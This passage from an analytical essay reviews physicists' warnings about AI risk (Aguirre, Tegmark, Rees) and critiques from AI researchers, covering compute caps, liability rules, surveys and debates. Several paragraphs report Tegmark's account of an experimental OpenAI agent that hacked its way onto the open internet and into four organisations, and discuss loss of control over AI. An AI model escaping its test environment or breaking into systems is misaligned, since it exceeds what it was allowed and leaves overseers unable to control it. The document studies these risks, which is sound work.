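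The chips could help with enforcement. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages, and could be made to run only with a licence that expires after a set amount of computing. A regulator could also estimate a chip's location by timing its replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within a thousandth of a second cannot be more than 150 kilometres away. Other features would let a chip exchange data only with approved chips, which would limit the size of a cluster. Aguirre points out that phones already use similar hardware to block unapproved operating systems, though phone makers do not usually have to protect it from a government that owns thousands of the devices and wants to bypass the restrictions.

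The greater problem is that fixed caps grow weaker. Aguirre cites a study that found the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need a hundredth of that, 10²⁵, in about five years. He admits that if the trend held for the most capable systems, a cap wouldn't be useful for long. The caps could give governments a few years to build something better, but they won't work permanently unless governments keep lowering them.

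### Tools that turn into agents

Instead of AGI, Aguirre wants developers to build tool AI, which may be very capable but which people can control. Caps alone would not bring this about, so he also proposes liability rules. A company whose system combined all three properties would be liable for any harm the system caused, even if no one had been careless, and its executives might face criminal charges. A company that could show that its system lacked one of the properties, or that the property was safely limited, would face only ordinary negligence rules.

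A critic can object that a tool is too easily turned into an agent. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but a programmer can write a short loop that gives it a goal, asks for the next step, carries the step out, reports the result and asks again. The owner has a strong reason to turn the chatbot into an agent this way, because an agent needs less supervision. Aguirre supports the objection in his own essay, where he writes that language models "can be made agents via wrappers" and gives a 90 per cent chance that AI will reach human-level agency through existing methods combined with known techniques. In 2026 Tegmark told Democracy Now! that passive chatbots were "so yesterday" while discussing an experimental OpenAI agent. By his account, the agent spent four and a half days on a task, then hacked its way onto the open internet and into four other organisations.

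Aguirre's scheme can accommodate part of this. His tools include some agents, provided that they are narrow and controllable, so he would not ban a weak or specialised model run in a loop. The loop matters when the model is already general and highly capable. In that case, the liability rules would give a company strong reasons not to add one, and the limit on speed would apply to the model and loop together. But neither helps much once anyone can download a capable model, and Aguirre notes that users can remove the safeguards from such models. Keeping AI systems as tools would therefore also require limits on which models companies may release, or on how capable the models inside the tools may become.

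### The cost of waiting

Delaying superintelligence could also lead to deaths that it might have prevented. Aguirre lists cures for most diseases, an end to ageing and clean energy from fusion among the benefits people hope to get from it. He accepts that all of these would be good with few drawbacks, but argues that specialised tools can deliver such benefits without AGI. According to the Keep the Future Human website, AI held to about human level would still benefit medicine and research enormously, and people could later decide to go further. Key4biz's *Max Tegmark, chi è il fisico del MIT che vuole fermare l’AI*, an Italian profile, reports that Tegmark also sees potential benefits in purpose-built systems, particularly in medicine and science, but strongly opposes AGI.

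This reduces the harm of waiting but does not remove it, unless tools would find the cures just as quickly. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, a ten-year delay would mean some 600 million deaths, equal to about 7 per cent of the people now alive. On that extreme assumption, and ignoring future generations, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about seven percentage points. If superintelligence prevented fewer deaths, the threshold would be lower. Whether a delay is justified depends on how large the danger is and how much the delay would reduce it, and people who put the danger at 1 per cent can reasonably reject a long delay.

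### Tegmark's change of tone

*Life 3.0* is a hopeful book. It sets out twelve possible futures, from an egalitarian utopia to extinction, and invites readers to decide which they want. Some later chapters look forward to life spreading through the cosmos. In the epilogue Tegmark calls himself a mindful optimist, someone who expects good things to happen if people plan carefully and work for them. He was encouraged by having brought AI researchers and company leaders together to discuss safety. *Publishers Weekly* remarked at the time that his call for research on controlling superintelligence was hard to reconcile with his admission that control would be almost impossible.

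By 2023 Tegmark was asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In 2025 he backed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and urged companies to calculate the probability that it would escape control, which he named the Compton constant. He went further in the autumn of 2026, in an interview with the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera titled *L’intelligenza artificiale è fuori controllo* (Luna, 2026). The interview took place at the Vatican, where the Future of Life Institute and the Pontifical Academy for Life were holding a closed seminar on AI.

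Tegmark told Luna that he wanted outsiders to step in because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all broken promises. He saw the situation as a Greek tragedy in which Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis each thought AI so dangerous that they trusted none of the other three with it. In his view, each might understand the curse but couldn't break it alone, so the rest of the world had to help them. Tegmark's account of the machines has changed little since 2017, but he seems to have lost confidence that the people building them could agree among themselves to be careful.

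The Greek news site Newsbomb, in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου*, quotes a starker remark by Tegmark from the same interview, that the loss of control over AI has already happened. Newsbomb takes this to mean that no company or government can stop the race by itself, which is true. As a claim about the AI systems themselves, the remark goes well beyond the evidence. An agent that breaks out of a test has escaped its supervisors for a time, and Tegmark had said in July that the OpenAI incident did no enormous harm and was a "canary in the coal mine". He also remains hopeful, telling the Corriere that people in the United States were hungry for moral leadership and predicting an enormous change.

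## Martin Rees's case: AI as one of several catastrophic risks

Rees was warning about new technology a decade before Tegmark and Aguirre founded FLI. He wants governments to prepare for many kinds of disaster, whereas they want to stop one technology.

### The odds he gave in 2003

*Our Final Century*, published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*, covered genetically modified organisms, self-reproducing nanomachines and superintelligent robots, along with environmental disasters and hazards from space. Rees put the odds at "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation on earth" would last until 2100. The British diplomat Crispin Tickell quoted the line in *A darker future for our pale blue dot* and replied that he had more faith in human ingenuity.

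The figure was a personal judgement, since there is no record of collapsed global civilisations from which to calculate a frequency. The reviewer in The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* thought the number eye-catching but little more than a guess. Rees himself said in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* that he was no expert in many of the relevant sciences, had quoted people who were, and was not predicting the end of the world. The book's subtitle, "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", made the figure's meaning less clear, because the collapse of a civilisation need not be an existential risk.

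If the risk were the same every year, even odds over 97 years would mean a risk of about 0.7 per cent a year. Civilisation would then have had an 85 per cent chance of reaching 2026, so its survival so far is hardly evidence against Rees's estimate.

By the time he published *On the Future* (2018), Rees spoke less of collapse. In a Sunday Times interview excerpted by CSER, his Cambridge centre, he said that the century would be a "bumpy ride" and that people would be lucky to avoid catastrophic setbacks. This forecast was milder than his 2003 one but more confident. *If Science Is to Save Us* (2022) focuses more on remedies and argues that the public should help decide how societies apply science.

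### Few people, fragile networks, short horizons

Rees starts from the number of people who can do serious harm. Making a nuclear weapon takes elaborate equipment that inspectors can look for. Biotechnology needs only small equipment with many legitimate uses, and thousands of laboratories study or modify dangerous pathogens, as Rees told the House of Lords in *Biosecurity and Infectious Diseases* (2024). He expects governments, and terrorists with definite aims, to avoid releasing an engineered germ because they can't predict where it will spread. His nightmare is a deranged loner who has the skill to make such a germ and doesn't care who catches it. He also fears accidents, such as the 2007 leak from the Pirbright laboratory that caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain.

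On this view the danger can grow even if people become no more malicious. Suppose N people are each able to cause a catastrophe, and each has the same small, independent chance p of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, a thousand such people create a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and a million create a risk of 63 per cent. Nobody knows N or p, but Rees expected that by 2020 "thousands – even millions" of people would have the ability. With p at one in a million, that range runs from a remote danger to near-certain disaster within a few years.

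The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks p is tiny. He argues that few people want senseless destruction, and that even fewer also have the knowledge, intelligence and discipline to engineer a superbug. He adds that lone geniuses rarely accomplish technical feats, and that plots involving more people tend to fail through incompetence, betrayal or surveillance. His argument is strong against the threat from loners, but it does little to address laboratory accidents, which require no malice.

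Rees next argues that modern societies spread damage. European villages kept functioning in the fourteenth century when the Black Death killed half their people. Rees told the Lords in 2024 that, today, serious unrest could begin once hospitals were overwhelmed, before a disease had killed even 1 per cent of the population. The COVID-19 pandemic partly supports his argument, since a medical emergency closed schools and interrupted manufacturing across the world. But public order held in northern Italy in March 2020, even though patients overwhelmed hospitals there.

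The last part of the mechanism is that governments neglect rare disasters. Speaking in *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), Rees complained that Britain's published risk register had rated no pandemic except influenza as a major threat, drew on little advice from outside experts and gave likelihoods only for the next two years. He wanted plans to cover about twenty years. The period matters because a disaster with a 1 per cent chance each year has a 2 per cent chance of happening within two years, which a minister may ignore, but an 18 per cent chance within twenty.

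### The bet with Pinker

Rees publicly tested part of this argument on Long Bets, a website for wagers about the future. He predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. "Bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Under the rules, which Ostertag reproduces in *All We Have Is Each Other*, the highest figure from any of three public health bodies would decide the bet, and casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment but exclude indirect deaths. Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity.

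COVID-19 easily passed the bet's threshold. The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren't ready* (2021) cited 1.8 million deaths in 2020 and declared Rees the winner, but the death toll alone could not decide the bet, which excluded natural pandemics. The outcome depended on whether the virus had come from a laboratory or an animal.

*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), a New Statesman article by both men, explains why they put off settling the bet when it fell due. In the first week of January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men agreed at once that they could not dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

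In 2022 they adopted a new rule under which Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of eleven listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley, who favours the leak theory, went through the list that December and found that most of the agencies had taken no position and that none was likely to. Metaculus, the forecasting site that Aguirre co-founded, resolved its matching question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*, as "No". Pinker won on the agreed terms.

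The rule favoured Pinker because an agency's silence counted the same as its rejection of a leak. In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) accepted that his win did not resolve the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he would put the probability of a leak at 0.6, so he thought he probably deserved to lose. Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a leak, but he hoped nobody would ever find out, because identifying a culprit would worsen relations between the United States and China.

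Scientific assessments have since leaned the other way. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that the weight of evidence suggested an animal origin, though the WHO's head kept every hypothesis open. Twenty-three of the group's 27 original members later repeated the finding in a Nature article, excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID’s origins*, and added that certainty would require more data. The bet is therefore poor evidence for either man's view. Even a clear result would have been a single outcome over a few years, and Rees's case concerns a whole century.

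### What he fears from AI

In 2018 Rees was mostly concerned with present uses of AI. His speech in the Lords, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), dealt with facial recognition, fake videos, cyberattacks, lost jobs, and algorithms that might influence a prison sentence without explanation. He doubted that machines would soon understand people. A computer can play millions of games against itself, but he thought that to learn how people behave, it would have to watch them in real homes and workplaces, at the slow pace of ordinary life. If machines ever got past that barrier, which he thought they might not, their speed could give them an advantage over humans.

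In July 2023, some months after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, Rees told the Lords that talk of human extinction "may be scaremongering". But in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), he compared the misuse or malfunction of AI to a pandemic in scale. He said he worried less about an AI takeover than about dependence on connected networks. If one failed and took down the electricity grid, satellite navigation or the internet, the breakdown could spread around the world.

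He was blunter in *Μάρτιν Ρις* (2026), an interview with Manolis Andriotakis of the Greek newspaper Kathimerini. He called the singularity, the runaway advance in machine intelligence that the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts, pure science fiction. It was far from obvious, he said, that powerful computers would interact with the real world as Kurzweil imagines. He thought the greatest immediate danger was relying too heavily on global networks controlled by AI, such as air traffic control and supply chains, and he asked readers to imagine a large city without power or internet for just a few days. He still opened a speech on an AI regulation bill that June by welcoming machines that help with routine legal work, accountancy and even surgery, according to Westminster Brief's *Lord Rees of Ludlow*.

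This ranking is reasonable because societies already depend on networks that can fail through a bug or sabotage, even if no machine is cleverer than a person. Rees's reason for dismissing a takeover now looks weaker. Language models have learned a great deal about people from text, without spending years in anyone's home. The OpenAI agent that Tegmark described in 2026 broke into other organisations' computers without a body, so physical weakness is not much of a barrier to a system that can do harm through the networks Rees worries about. In 2023 Rees said it was still unclear whether machines would show wide-ranging superhuman intelligence. He has since become more doubtful, although the systems have improved.

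Rees nevertheless expects that humanity's distant descendants will probably be electronic. The two views are compatible because he is thinking of the six billion years the Sun will keep shining, while the singularity is supposed to arrive within decades. He does not regard such a succession as a disaster in itself, and a New Statesman reviewer of one of his books found him almost cheerful about humanity's obsolescence. In 2026 he said that people should welcome electronic successors if they are conscious and can appreciate the universe, but that it would be very sad if they cannot. He added that his views on this were still open.

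### Advocacy in the House of Lords

Rees sits in the Lords as a crossbencher, a member with no party. His clearest result there was a special committee, set up after the pandemic, on how the country assesses and plans for all kinds of risk. Lord Arbuthnot, the former Conservative minister who chaired it, told the Lords that Rees had proposed it (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). Arbuthnot recalled that the official estimate for a coronavirus pandemic had been up to 100 deaths, and said that some 211,000 people had died by the time he spoke.

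Rees was a member of the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning. Its *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) shows that the witnesses one morning included a researcher from the Cambridge centre he had co-founded and the director of the Leverhulme centre. The physicists' institutes could thus present their ideas directly to Parliament. Because Rees was helping to question a member of his own centre, the session was a less demanding test of its ideas than it could have been.

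The government's resilience framework included much of what the committee wanted. According to Rees, it proposed a head of resilience equal in rank to the National Security Adviser, an annual statement to Parliament, a training academy and national exercises. It left out an independent statutory institute that could tell Parliament whether ministers' claims about preparedness were true. This was arguably the committee's most important recommendation, since Rees complains that governments neglect rare disasters when nobody makes them pay attention. Any government would probably have revised its plans after the pandemic, so it is hard to say how much of the framework is due to the committee. In 2024 Rees welcomed improvements to the risk register and a new biological security strategy, but still thought the world was unprepared.

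### Where he parts from Tegmark and Aguirre

Tegmark and Aguirre consider superintelligence a different kind of danger, because nobody could repair the damage if it escaped control. The AI disasters Rees fears most are ones that people would survive and have to recover from, so he emphasizes resilience, meaning backups, clear authority in an emergency, and practice at using both.

There is a good argument for dealing with many risks together. If five independent dangers each had a 10 per cent chance of striking this century, the chance of at least one striking would be 41 per cent. One disaster can also set off another, and some precautions help against several: a hospital with its own generator can cope with a cyberattack, a storm or a failed grid. But the argument holds only if the dangers are roughly comparable and someone will be left to recover. If Tegmark and Aguirre are right about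 superintelligence, neither condition is met, and such precautions would do little against an opponent that could out-plan everyone.

Rees also differs from Tegmark and Aguirre over rules. In 2023 he asked for thorough testing of new algorithms before wide use, as regulators require for drugs, while they want a ban. But drug regulators refuse approval until the maker has shown that the product is safe, so if Aguirre is right that nobody could show this for a superintelligence, the same standard would amount to a ban.

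Rees is more doubtful about enforcement. He thinks rules on biotechnology will work no better worldwide than drug or tax laws, and he warned in 2023 that AI companies could move between countries to avoid regulation. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, told the Lords in January 2026 that a moratorium on superintelligence would be unenforceable (Hansard, 2026). But Rees's contrast between nuclear weapons and biotechnology gives Aguirre some support, since inspectors could look for large chip clusters much as they look for nuclear plants. A capable model that anyone can download is more like biotechnology, so Rees's pessimism about enforcement fully applies to it.

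### Pinker's objection

Pinker also thinks warnings of doom can do harm. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic, citing the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its supporters justified by the fear of weapons of mass destruction. He added that people who believe humanity is finished may see no point in solving its problems. In the article with Rees, he said such warnings still spread because audiences see pessimists as serious and responsible, and optimists as complacent. He also said that doomsday predictions are easy to make and that all of them have been wrong so far.

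Rees replied that gains and losses are not symmetrical. The declines in violence, poverty and disease that Pinker cites are real, but one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains, as investors know, and the worst possible loss grows as technology becomes more powerful and the world more connected. This is a good answer to the claim that past progress should reassure us, but it does not address the point about false alarms, which can also cause sudden, enormous losses. Rees and Pinker are closer on that point than their bet suggests. In their joint article, they warned that proof of a laboratory leak could turn people against science and lead to crippling regulation that slows progress against disease. Two years later, Rees used the word "scaremongering" about AI.

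## The case against treating physicists as authorities on AI

Neither Rees nor Pinker builds AI systems, and several people who do have asked why the public should take its view of AI from an astronomer. Their complaint often mixes four objections: physicists don't know how AI works, their fame takes the place of an argument, their training makes them trust simple models too much, and their warnings draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Any of these could be true without the others. Surveys can show whether people who know more about AI worry less, and an experimenter could test the effect of fame by putting different names on the same warning. Physicists' past predictions would show whether they rely too heavily on simple models. One could look at opinion, news coverage, budgets and laws to see whether talk of extinction pushes out other concerns.

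### Brooks, Ng and LeCun

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba. In July 2017 TechCrunch asked him about Elon Musk's claim that AI is an existential threat. Brooks replied that the people who call AI an existential threat, including Hawking and Rees, "don't work in AI themselves". He said that people who do work in AI know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product. A blog post from the following month, *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), reproduces his answer. In an earlier radio interview, WBUR's *'We Hardly Understand Anything'* (2016), Brooks had explained why he thought Hawking and Musk were wrong.

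Besides asking for credentials, Brooks said that when a person performs one task very well, we can guess what else that person can do, and that outsiders wrongly make the same guess about machines. For example, a human Go champion can also explain the rules and cook dinner, but the program that beat the champion could only play Go. An engineer who has watched a robot fail to open a door knows how narrow such abilities are, while someone who has only read about the Go victory may not.

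In the introduction to *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), his book of interviews with leading AI researchers, Martin Ford noted that very prominent people had issued dire warnings about AI, "none of whom are actual AI experts". Rodney Brooks told Ford that he did not expect superintelligence any time soon, because nothing AI researchers had built was "anywhere near as good as an insect". This was a good criticism of the systems of 2017, but language models have weakened it, since a single model can write software, translate and discuss medicine. It still holds for robots, which struggle with rough ground that an insect crosses easily.

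Brooks also objected to regulating a danger that nobody could describe in any detail. Two days after Musk called for rules on AI, Brooks suggested to an audience at MIT that they discuss regulating the self-driving system in Musk's cars, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He meant that nobody could usefully work on the problem yet, not that it could never arise. In 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to bring in rules that would burden their open-source competitors. That may be true of some companies, but it fits the physicists badly, since the ban on superintelligence that Tegmark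 and Aguirre want would restrict the largest companies most.

Yann LeCun, who developed a type of neural network widely used to recognise images and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the bluntest of the three. He called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

### What AI researchers think of the risk

If Brooks is right, people who work in AI should worry much less than outsiders do. In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They received 2,778 replies, from about 15 per cent of those contacted. Grace's team asked randomly chosen groups of respondents slightly different questions about the extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

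| What respondents judged | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI cause such an outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Such an outcome follows from people's inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Advances in AI cause such an outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply, but even if everyone who did not reply put the risk at zero, about 6 per cent of those contacted would still put it at 10 per cent or more. Of the respondents, 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Familiarity with AI therefore does not lead researchers as a group to dismiss the danger.

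Working in AI does not make researchers' estimates reliable either. When AI researchers were surveyed, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction through loss of control was twice their median for AI causing extinction by any route, which is inconsistent because the second includes the first. Their forecast dates were also unstable. The year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

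Building a system and forecasting its effects are different skills. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, points out that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, encouraged by vague basic concepts and the rewards of attention. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with an excellent record on short-term questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. A reader who wants to defer to experts must therefore choose between experts on AI and experts on forecasting, and neither group has a track record on events of this kind.

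### Galanos and the "expanding experts"

Vassilis Galanos, who studies the sociology of technology, wrote the fullest academic criticism of the famous commentators. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2018) examines the public warnings that prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs gave between 2014 and 2018. Galanos calls these commentators "expanding experts" because they had undeniable standing in one field and extended it to another where their knowledge was questionable.

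Galanos traced how the warnings reached governments by arranging statements in the press and policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States in chronological order. In 2014 Hawking and Musk spoke of AI as a threat to human existence, and Tegmark and Bill Gates publicly supported them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a best-selling book on superintelligence the same year. By 2016 proposals to regulate AI and robotics often cited Hawking by name, according to Galanos's later doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Galanos found hardly any AI specialists in these debates and recommended that governments include them. In the 2018 article, Galanos also called for research into how the famous commentators were connected and into the origins and purposes of the new institutes on risk.

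This is good evidence that well-known outsiders helped put the subject before governments, but weaker evidence that they changed what governments did, because a chronology can't show what officials would have written without them. The documents suggest a limited effect. A 2016 draft report on robotics for the European Parliament warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and threaten human survival, but its practical proposals mostly concerned matters such as legal liability and a register of robots. That October, a White House report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

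Nerlich's survey of about 200 British newspaper articles gives some support to the complaint about fame. From 2015 Musk's name appeared more often, alongside those of Rees and Bostrom, so the regular voices were an entrepreneur, an astrophysicist and a philosopher. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt warned that year that a simple program could become an existential risk if it operated on a large enough scale, just as a virus does harm without thinking. Nerlich saw him as a lone voice. But she had searched for the phrase "existential risk", which Bostrom used and Rees's centre has in its name, so her search would have missed AI researchers who voiced similar worries in other words.

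Neither Galanos nor Nerlich measured how far a famous name changes what readers believe. To do that, researchers could randomly assign readers to three groups and give them all the same text, attributed to a cosmologist for one group, attributed to an AI researcher for another, and unsigned for the third. They could then compare the groups' beliefs. If the text persuaded more people with the cosmologist's name than without a name, the name would have influenced them. The experiment would not test whether the text was true.

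Galanos does not treat AI specialists as neutral. For the thesis, Galanos interviewed 25 of them in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They complained that hype could damage their research by making people expect or fear more than it could deliver, but many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding. Galanos also suggests that the frightening publicity may have helped to sell AI, by analogy with a 2010 study in which bad reviews increased sales of little-known authors' books because more people heard of them. If so, the physicists may have helped to advertise the technology they were warning against, although nobody can infer the size of that effect from a study of book reviews.

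### Warnings from inside the field

Even in 2014, warnings about AI came from inside the field as well as outside it. Stuart Russell, already a leading AI researcher, co-wrote the article that began Hawking's campaign. The headline named only Hawking, but that is a better example of how newspapers use fame than of physicists acting without expert support. Hawking's warning also had a precedent in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Galanos notes that Hawking's remark about the best or worst thing to happen to humanity resembles one that Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, made about that field in 1950.

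The balance of opinion among leading AI specialists changed in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May and warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Yoshua Bengio had thought superintelligence was a long way off, but changed his mind after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Two of the three now agree with the physicists that the danger is serious, so anyone who tells the public to trust the experts needs to specify which experts they mean.

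Hinton's and Bengio's support refutes the suggestion that someone has to be ignorant of AI to fear it. It does not prove that Hawking reasoned well, because they had seen language models that he did not live to see, and a person can reach a correct conclusion for poor reasons. A talk abstract by Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, describes Hawking and Musk as having "little to no AI programming knowledge", but treats Hinton's warnings as part of a contest over who defines AI. That may explain why newspapers listened to Hinton, but it gives critics no reason to think he is wrong.

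The boundary between the two fields is also less clear than Brooks's remark implies. In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, a physicist who had used ideas from the physics of magnetic materials to build a neural network that stores memories in 1982. Hopfield said in 2024 that, as a physicist, he was unnerved by a technology whose limits he did not understand. Tegmark now does technical research on AI. In 2023 he and Wes Gurnee, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that a place's approximate latitude and longitude could be calculated from the numbers inside a language model as it processed the place's name.

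The objection about knowledge therefore applies much more to Hawking and Rees than to Tegmark. But finding a map inside a neural network does not qualify anyone to say how governments will behave in a race or how likely extinction is. Tegmark has no more formal expertise on those questions than Brooks or LeCun.

### Physicists who doubt the warnings

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, agrees with Hawking and Tegmark that AGI is possible. In a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, he argued that it must be, because a computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain. But he thinks that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, and that nobody understands how people do this. He therefore doesn't think faster chips and more data will produce AGI without a philosophical breakthrough.

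Deutsch also denies that AGI would be a new kind of danger. He argues that a machine that could create explanations would be a person, and that societies have always had to cope with exceptionally creative people who might turn to evil. This is reassuring only if such machines would be similar to human criminals in speed and number. But many copies of a program can run at once, and a city that can cope with one brilliant criminal might not cope with a million who cooperate. The break-ins by OpenAI's agent in 2026 also suggest that a system can do damage without creating explanations in Deutsch's sense.

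Lawrence Krauss, an American cosmologist, wrote for Edge in 2015 that he did not share most of the concerns about thinking machines and was excited by the prospect of them. He estimated that a digital computer with the brain's processing power and memory would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's entire power consumption. A brain uses about 10 watts, so the gap is a factor of 10¹², or about 40 doublings. Computers had been doubling their efficiency about every three years, and at that rate closing the gap would take about 120 years.

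Krauss took the risks of AI seriously enough to help organise a 2017 workshop in Arizona at which researchers imagined AI disasters and how to prevent them. But his calculation has the fault that critics find in the alarmists. It assumes that a machine must match the brain's hardware to match its abilities, and that it must be as efficient as a brain before it matters. Language models do a great deal of intellectual work on a tiny fraction of 10 terawatts. Hawking's appeal to faster chips in his last book erred in the opposite direction, so a taste for simple models can lead physicists to either mistake. Critics who see the same habit in Tegmark's hopes of proving AI safe can fairly say that it makes physicists too confident.

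Simple models have sometimes worked well in AI, however. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the curves became a useful forecasting tool in the following years. But they describe only how well a model predicts text. The physicists' warnings also depend on which abilities will appear at a given level of error and whether the model will do what its developers intend, and the curves don't predict either.

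### The Munk debate

In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Tegmark and Bengio defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience agreed with the motion and 33 per cent disagreed, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64 per cent agreed and 36 per cent disagreed. Munk Debates awarded the win to LeCun and Mitchell for the swing of three percentage points (*Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023).

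The swing means very little. Karl von Wendt, who sympathises with Tegmark and admits to being heavily biased, reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) that the voting system seems to have broken down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email afterwards. Nobody outside knows how many did. If no one had changed sides, but 80 per cent of the sceptics and only 70 per cent of the motion's supporters had answered the email, the result would have been 64 to 36, as reported.

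A notice from Munk Debates (2023) says that only 3 per cent of the audience changed their opinions. The votes don't show this, because they give only the net swing. If 13 per cent had moved towards LeCun and Mitchell and 10 per cent towards Tegmark and Bengio, the swing would still have been three points. The debate also didn't test whether physicists persuade people, because Tegmark's partner, Bengio, was one of the world's leading AI researchers.

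According to von Wendt, LeCun thought that superintelligence was possible but that important elements were still missing. He denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and expected engineers to keep AI docile and well-meaning people to have better AI than criminals. Mitchell thought that AI would remain below human level for a long time and that talk of extinction was ungrounded speculation. She also argued that a truly superintelligent machine would be smart enough to understand what people wanted. Aguirre's comparison with a psychopath is a direct reply to her, since a machine may understand what people want without caring about it.

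LeCun and Mitchell therefore both offered reassurance, but for different and partly conflicting reasons. Mitchell argued that machines will stay below human level, in which case LeCun's argument about docile superintelligence is unnecessary. LeCun expected superintelligence, so his reassurance depends largely on whether engineers can make it docile. His confidence that they will is a prediction about people as well as machines.

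### Price's low bar

Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded the Cambridge centre with Rees and Tallinn, argues that sceptics carry a heavier burden of proof than those who warn. In July 2023 he and Matthew Connolly criticised a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Price developed the criticism that October in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023), which states that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He takes no side on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

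His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had warned that cold weather might cause the rubber seals to fail. Their managers first supported them, then overruled them after NASA officials objected. NASA's management had set a target of no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100.

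Price suggests holding AI to a standard closer to that of airlines. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. By that standard, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is far too high to ignore.

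LeCun told the Munk audience that the danger was about as small as that of an asteroid wiping people out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. If LeCun is right, the risk is below Price's limit, but he also has to allow for being wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that he is wrong and the true risk is 10 per cent, the overall risk is at least one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times Price's limit. A sceptic who dismisses the danger therefore needs both a low estimate and extraordinary confidence in it. This is the strongest part of Price's argument, and it applies to AI researchers as much as to anyone else.

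A one-in-10-million risk of killing all eight billion people amounts to an average of 800 deaths, about as many as road accidents cause worldwide in six hours. A government that counted only people now alive might reasonably spend its money on road safety first. Price can defend such a strict limit only by giving great weight to future generations or to the rest of life on Earth, but he mentions the biosphere only in passing.

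The principle also doesn't establish which warnings deserve investigation. People can invent endless disasters, so someone has to judge whether a given one has even a tiny chance of happening. Price accepts this, and his first rule for new risks is to listen to experts, as far as one can identify them. He relies on Russell's standing in AI rather than Hawking's fame, so his argument doesn't support treating physicists as authorities in their own right.

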